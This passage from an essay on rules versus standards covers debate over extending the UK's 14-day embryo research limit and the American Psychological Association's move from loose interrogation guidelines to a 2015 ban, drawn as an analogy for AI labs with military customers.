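Opponents of extension say that supporters won permission for embryo research by promising a strict limit, then asked to move the limit once it began to restrict them. Montgomery reports that many critics call this a classic slippery slope. The Catholic Anscombe Centre said in 2023 that the HFEA's reform proposals would "radically deregulate" the field. The proposed limit has also risen from 28 days to 30 in two years, before Parliament has approved either, although different bodies proposed the two figures.

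The original reason for the limit hasn't changed. In the Lords in June 2026, the Bishop of Chelmsford, who had her own children through IVF, acknowledged that research between 14 and 28 days might lead to treatments. She still opposed it because she believes an embryo's moral status depends on its becoming an individual. Better culture techniques don't address her objection, and the prohibition only starts to matter once they make the research possible.

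The Nuffield Council's director, Danielle Hamm, accepted much of this when the council announced its review. She said the basic ethical considerations might be largely the same as in 1990, but scientific progress and changing social norms could affect how people weigh them. On this view, a rule should be hard to evade but open to change, provided the people entitled to decide change it in public. Britain has come close to that. The council held a citizens' summit with 110 people and sought out groups that medical research often neglects. Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that whether to change the rule is a question for society rather than science.

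Smajdor objects that the public learned about the expected benefits from the scientists who would gain most from an extension. She recalls that embryo researchers once promised cures for all manner of diseases, and thinks those claims now look exaggerated. The results of public engagement also depend on who takes part. The campaign group Right To Life UK says the HFEA ignored overwhelming opposition in its public consultation, whereas the public dialogues mostly found support for extension. People choose to answer a consultation, often because they feel strongly, while people in a dialogue hear from experts before they give a view. Neither result settles what an informed public would think, but both are available for anyone to criticise.

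Whether an extension would lead to further ones depends partly on Parliament's stated reason for it. Montgomery mentions one reason that would no longer apply after about day 28, when scientists can begin to learn something from embryos lost in miscarriages. A limit near that point would confine research to the period they cannot study in other ways. The developmental biologist Robin Lovell-Badge instead stresses how little anyone understands about days 14 to 30, when organs such as the heart begin to form. That is a good reason to want the research, but much the same argument could support research at day 40. An extension to 28 days would also pass the point when the nervous system begins to form, so supporters could no longer rely on the Warnock committee's cautious approach to pain, although an embryo at that stage is very unlikely to feel any.

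How the limit is changed also matters. Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA, suggested in the June debate that a reformed Act could allow an extension by statutory instrument. Ministers draft these orders, and Parliament can usually approve or reject them but not amend them. This would avoid the crowded parliamentary timetable that has helped protect the limit since 2016, but it would also make every later extension easier than the first.

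## Psychologists and military interrogations: from case-by-case judgement to a ban

In August 2015 the American Psychological Association (APA) barred psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. For much of the preceding decade it had defended a policy that let them advise interrogators and left the hardest ethical questions to each psychologist's judgement. No older case is closer to that of an AI lab with a military customer. The APA set limits on skilled work that the Pentagon valued, much of it secret, and badly wanted the Pentagon's goodwill. Unlike a lab, however, the APA did not sell the service, so it could not withdraw it. Its members could also outvote its leaders, which a lab's employees cannot do.

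Most of what the public knows about the APA's dealings comes from an investigation that the association commissioned from the law firm Sidley Austin. The resulting report, *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), drew on more than 50,000 documents and interviews with 148 people. Several of the people criticised in the report are still fighting it in court.

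### What psychology owed the Pentagon

The Pentagon is one of the largest employers of psychologists in the United States and gives the field many millions of dollars in grants and contracts. It also ran a trial programme that trained psychologists to prescribe psychiatric drugs, which normally only doctors could do. Despite this support, the APA refused military advertisements in 1991 because the armed forces discriminated against gay men and lesbians. It lifted that ban in 2004.

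The APA was mainly after future work and, unlike a supplier caught in a hold-up, had no expensive facilities to lose. By early 2005 the Pentagon was deciding how psychologists and psychiatrists could support interrogations, and APA officials wanted psychologists to get the leading role.

Under Standard 1.02 of the APA's ethics code, as revised in 2002, a psychologist whose ethical duties conflicted with the law or a military order had to try to resolve the conflict, but could obey if that failed. Critics called this a "Nuremberg defense", after the Nazi defendants who pleaded that they had followed orders. Hoffman and colleagues found that the APA had made the meaningful changes to the standard before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and not to help interrogators. Psychologists in prisons, the military and private practice had worried about such conflicts, including with court orders.

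The government's reading of the law made the clause dangerous. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that causing physical pain was torture only if the pain matched that of a serious injury, such as organ failure, and that mental harm had to last for months or years. A psychologist who deferred to the law was therefore relying on lawyers for the same government that wanted the interrogations. OpenAI's limits have a similar weakness because they draw their content from existing law and Pentagon policy.

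### The 2005 task force

In November 2004 the New York Times reported that the Red Cross had found psychologists involved in treatment at Guantanamo Bay that was "tantamount to torture". The APA responded by setting up a task force on ethics and national security. APA staff first suggested ten members, four of them from the military or the Pentagon. The board asked for nominations instead and received 111 names, about 70 per cent of them from outside the military and government.

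The selection committee nevertheless chose six task force members with Pentagon ties and three without, plus a chair who did not vote. The day before the committee met, Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantanamo, sent a letter naming five of the six. Her husband, Russ Newman, ran the APA's most powerful department. He helped plan the task force and spoke forcefully at its meeting. The APA never disclosed the conflict of interest.

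The task force met for three days in June 2005 and agreed on 12 statements. The first, in the American Psychological Association's *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security* (2005), forbids psychologists to take any part in torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The task force called this statement absolute and worded it as a rule. But it did not define torture or the other terms, although newspapers had already reported how narrowly the administration defined them.

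Michael Wessells, one of the three outsiders, wanted to take the definitions from the Geneva Conventions. The Pentagon's members said they could not publicly oppose their government's position. Gerald Koocher, the APA's president-elect, called international law a "distraction". The final text records a disagreement over whether to use human rights standards or American law as the test, and repeats that psychologists "may adhere to the requirements of the law" when a conflict between law and ethics persists. It also allows, but does not require, psychologists to refuse unjust orders.

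### "Safe, legal, ethical and effective"

The task force's other main limit was that psychologists should keep their work "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". The phrase came from the military customer. Morgan Banks, a senior Army psychologist on the task force, had used it in a draft Pentagon policy he wrote with Dunivin, and he proposed it to the other members by email. Stephen Behnke, the APA's ethics director, then wrote a message recommending it, which the chair posted under her own name. Critics point out in Truthout's *Safe, Legal, Ethical, and Effective* that Guantanamo's operating procedures already described the psychologists' mission in the same words.

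"Safe" and "ethical" are standards, and in practice the psychologist advising the interrogator had to decide what they allowed. Banks thought some stress positions were safe. An early draft would have barred techniques that caused psychological distress, with a large exception for purposes such as preventing violence. Banks still objected and handwrote a replacement asking psychologists to be "mindful" that a detainee might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful.

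Wessells went along because Behnke promised that within four to six months there would be a casebook explaining the limits. Wessells resigned when it did not appear. In 2011 Behnke finally produced 30 pages of examples, which he planned to post on the APA's website "quietly, very quietly".

Banks and Behnke had a serious argument for keeping psychologists involved. People with complete control over others tend to treat them more and more harshly, which the military calls "behavioral drift". Psychologists already watched for it in courses where instructors play the captors of American soldiers, and they might do the same at a real interrogation. If so, a ban would remove the person best placed to keep an interrogation from becoming abusive.

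But the fourth word in the formula was "effective", so the psychologist had to help the interrogator get information as well as tell the interrogator when to stop, in a place where everyone feared another attack. Hoffman and colleagues add that coworkers can easily second-guess a psychologist's personal judgement that an interrogation has gone too far, whereas the psychologist could point to a clear line drawn by someone else. A rule against sleep deprivation, for example, would have made it easier for the safety monitor Banks and Behnke described to object.

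Within a week of the meeting, the APA's board declared an emergency and adopted the statements as policy by email. The APA then announced that its governing Council had endorsed them. *APA Interrogation Policies*, a critical account, says this was untrue. The APA's president assured New York Times readers that the guidelines were "strict".

In June 2006 the Pentagon made psychologists its first choice for advising interrogators, with psychiatrists as substitutes, as the APA had wanted. A senior official said the APA's "clear support" had influenced the decision. The main associations of American doctors and psychiatrists had refused to let their members take part, and Scientific American's *Keep Psychologists out of Interrogations at the Next Guantanamo* describes their policies as banning even a physician's presence. Their refusal so moved the work to psychologists. Hoffman and colleagues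 think a joint refusal, which nobody tried, might have put pressure on the Pentagon to change its position.

### Resolutions and a referendum

Critics inside the APA turned to its Council, which could overrule the board. In August 2006 the Council condemned torture again and adopted the United Nations definition of it. The resolution was meant to restrain the government, but it kept the government's reading of the law on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Its definition of such treatment came from a reservation that the United States had attached to the UN convention, and covered only what the US Constitution already prohibited.

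A year later the Council rejected a proposal to stop psychologists working at sites such as Guantanamo and instead listed forbidden techniques, including waterboarding, hooding and stress positions. The list was much closer to a rule than anything in the 2005 statements, but it still let psychologists help with isolation or sleep deprivation unless this caused significant suffering or a reasonable person would expect lasting harm. The Council removed that qualification in February 2008, after critics had drawn attention to it.

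Behnke helped write many of these texts. According to Hoffman and colleagues, he would offer to help the sponsors of a tough resolution with drafting, then replace any wording the Pentagon would dislike. He often cleared the APA's position with Banks beforehand. From 2006 he also taught ethics on the Army's training course for psychologists who supported interrogations. The Pentagon paid the APA for this work, and Behnke did not tell the board.

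In 2008 members bypassed the board and the Council by using a petition to force a referendum. They voted 8,792 to 6,157 to keep psychologists out of places that held people in violation of international law or the Constitution. Psychologists could still work there for the detainees or for an independent human rights group.

This flat prohibition passed with 59 per cent of the vote but changed almost nothing at Guantanamo. The APA treated it as policy but not as part of its enforceable ethics code, and did not say which sites broke the law. The Pentagon maintained that Guantanamo was lawful, so its psychologists stayed there.

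The older texts took years to amend or withdraw. Behnke obstructed changes to Standard 1.02 until the Council set a deadline. In February 2010 the Council amended the clause so that nobody could use it to justify violating human rights. It withdrew the task force's report in 2013, but the Pentagon's policy of that year still reprinted the report in full.

### The Hoffman report and its critics

Hoffman and colleagues concluded in July 2015 that APA officials had "colluded" with Pentagon officials to issue loose guidelines that restrained the military no more than its own rules did. They thought the APA officials mainly wanted to please the Pentagon, but also wanted better publicity and more work for psychologists. They also found that the APA had mishandled ethics complaints to protect prominent national security psychologists.

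The investigators rejected some of the worst accusations. They found no evidence that APA officials knew of a programme of "enhanced" interrogation, though officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided finding out. The investigators could not compel witnesses and had no security clearance, so they said much less about the military's conduct than about the APA's.

Three senior officials retired after the report came out, and the APA reportedly fired Behnke. Nadine Kaslow, a former president, apologised in Psychiatric News for "us not listening to the critics". Military psychologists were angry about the review itself. The Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* questions the accuracy and completeness of the review, which cost almost $5 million, and objects to the APA building new policy on it. Hoffman issued a list of corrections after the first version drew complaints.

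In 2017 Banks, Dunivin and Larry James, an Army psychologist who had also served on the task force, sued Hoffman, his firm and the APA for defamation. Behnke and Newman joined them, but their employment contracts required them to take their claims to arbitration. In the *En Banc Consolidated Reply Brief of Appellants* (2024), Banks, Dunivin and James argue that the investigators held documents contradicting their main conclusion. If the Pentagon's rules already prohibited abuse by 2005, copying them into the APA's guidelines looks much less sinister.

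The suit is still under way. The trial court dismissed it under a District of Columbia law against meritless suits over public debate. An appeals panel reversed the dismissal on May 15, 2026, and the defendants asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' case page, *Banks v. Hoffman* (2023, since updated). The panel thought a jury could read a March 2005 guidance document for psychologists as contradicting the report. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which supports the defendants, argues that choosing one reasonable reading of an ambiguous document is not defamation of a public official. No court has yet decided whether the collusion finding is true.

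The answer matters greatly to the people named, but less for understanding how the limit worked. The vague wording is in the task force's own report, and Behnke and the chair both admitted that he wrote nearly all her messages. Even if the Pentagon's rules in 2005 were as good as the plaintiffs believe, an ethics code that copies the customer's rules gives no protection if the customer later adopts worse ones.

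### The ban and the Pentagon's response

On August 7, 2015, five weeks after Hoffman delivered the report, the APA's Council voted for a ban by 157 to 1, with six abstentions and one recusal. James cast the only vote against. Under the ban, psychologists may not conduct, supervise, assist in or be present at a national security interrogation for any military or intelligence agency, or for its contractors. They also may not advise on detention conditions that would make such an interrogation easier.

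The Council allowed exceptions for ordinary police work and for domestic detention where the Constitution protects the detainee. Psychologists may also advise the government on humane interrogation policy, as long as the advice does not concern a particular detainee. The Council dropped the American reservation from its definition of cruel treatment. It also closed the gap in the 2008 referendum by relying on United Nations bodies, which had already condemned Guantanamo, to determine which sites broke international law.

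| Limit | What someone had to decide | Who decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 code | Whether the law or an order required the act | The government and its commanders |
| 2005 statements | Whether a technique was safe, legal, ethical and effective | The psychologist on the spot, under the government's reading of the law |
| 2007 resolution | Whether a technique was on the list and, for a few, whether it would do lasting harm | The Council for most techniques, the psychologist for the rest |
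| 2008 referendum | Whether a site broke the law | In practice, the Pentagon |
| 2015 ban | Whether a psychologist took part or was present | Anyone who knew who was there |

Enforcing the ban also takes much less evidence than enforcing the earlier limits. A duty roster might be enough to show a breach of the ban, whereas an investigator applying the 2005 statements would have needed to know what an interrogator did and what the psychologist advised. Jean Maria Arrigo, another outsider on the 2005 task force, had asked whether a professional body could enforce any ethical guidelines in a classified setting, but Koocher had dismissed the question.

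The Pentagon complied more readily than it had in 2008. By the end of 2015 General John Kelly, whose command included Guantanamo, had withdrawn psychologists from a wide range of work with detainees there. In January 2016 Brad Carson, a senior Pentagon official, asked the APA to reconsider. He argued that nobody could foresee the next war and that an ethics code had to suit every kind of conflict. This usual objection to a rule has some force, since the ban excludes even a psychologist who would only teach interrogators to build rapport. The Council kept the ban.

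The ban faced a harder test in August 2018, when military psychologists asked the Council to let them treat detainees at Guantanamo. The ban prevented this because they worked for the military, even if a detainee badly needed the care. Opponents of the change argued that detainees whom psychologists had helped interrogate could hardly trust a military psychologist as a therapist. The Council rejected the change by 105 votes to 57. It kept to the rule even though doing so could plausibly cause harm in this case. Schauer would use such cases to distinguish a real rule from a rule of thumb.

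### Why the ban has held

The wording of the 2015 ban explains much of how it took effect. The 2008 referendum was also an outright prohibition, but the Pentagon could nominally comply with it by insisting that Guantanamo was lawful. The Council's 2015 wording left the Pentagon very little to interpret. However, the wording can't explain why the Council wanted such a ban after rejecting a weaker one eight years earlier.

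The scandal explains that better, though it changed the leadership more than the membership. Most members who voted in 2008 already wanted psychologists out of these sites. The Hoffman report discredited the officials who had resisted this and embarrassed everyone who had believed them. The report's effect may be fading. Only one voter opposed the ban in 2015, but about 35 per cent were willing to loosen it in 2018. However, the 2018 vote was about letting psychologists treat detainees, which is far easier to defend than helping to question them.

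The ban probably lasted mainly because the military needed fewer psychologists for interrogations. In January 2009 President Obama ordered the CIA to close its secret prisons and limited all interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual, and Congress made that limit law in November 2015. Guantanamo held about 500 men when the task force met, 116 when the Council voted for the ban and 15 by January 2025. The Pentagon could do without psychologists in the few interrogations that remained without much trouble, and psychologists gave up little because the military still employed them to treat its own troops.

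The 2005 task force worked when the government was frightened and held hundreds of detainees, and psychologists hoped for new jobs. The ban has never been tested under those conditions. If they returned, the Pentagon would not necessarily need the APA's permission, because a military psychologist needs a state licence but does not have to belong to the APA. Banks was not a member when he helped write its ethics policy.
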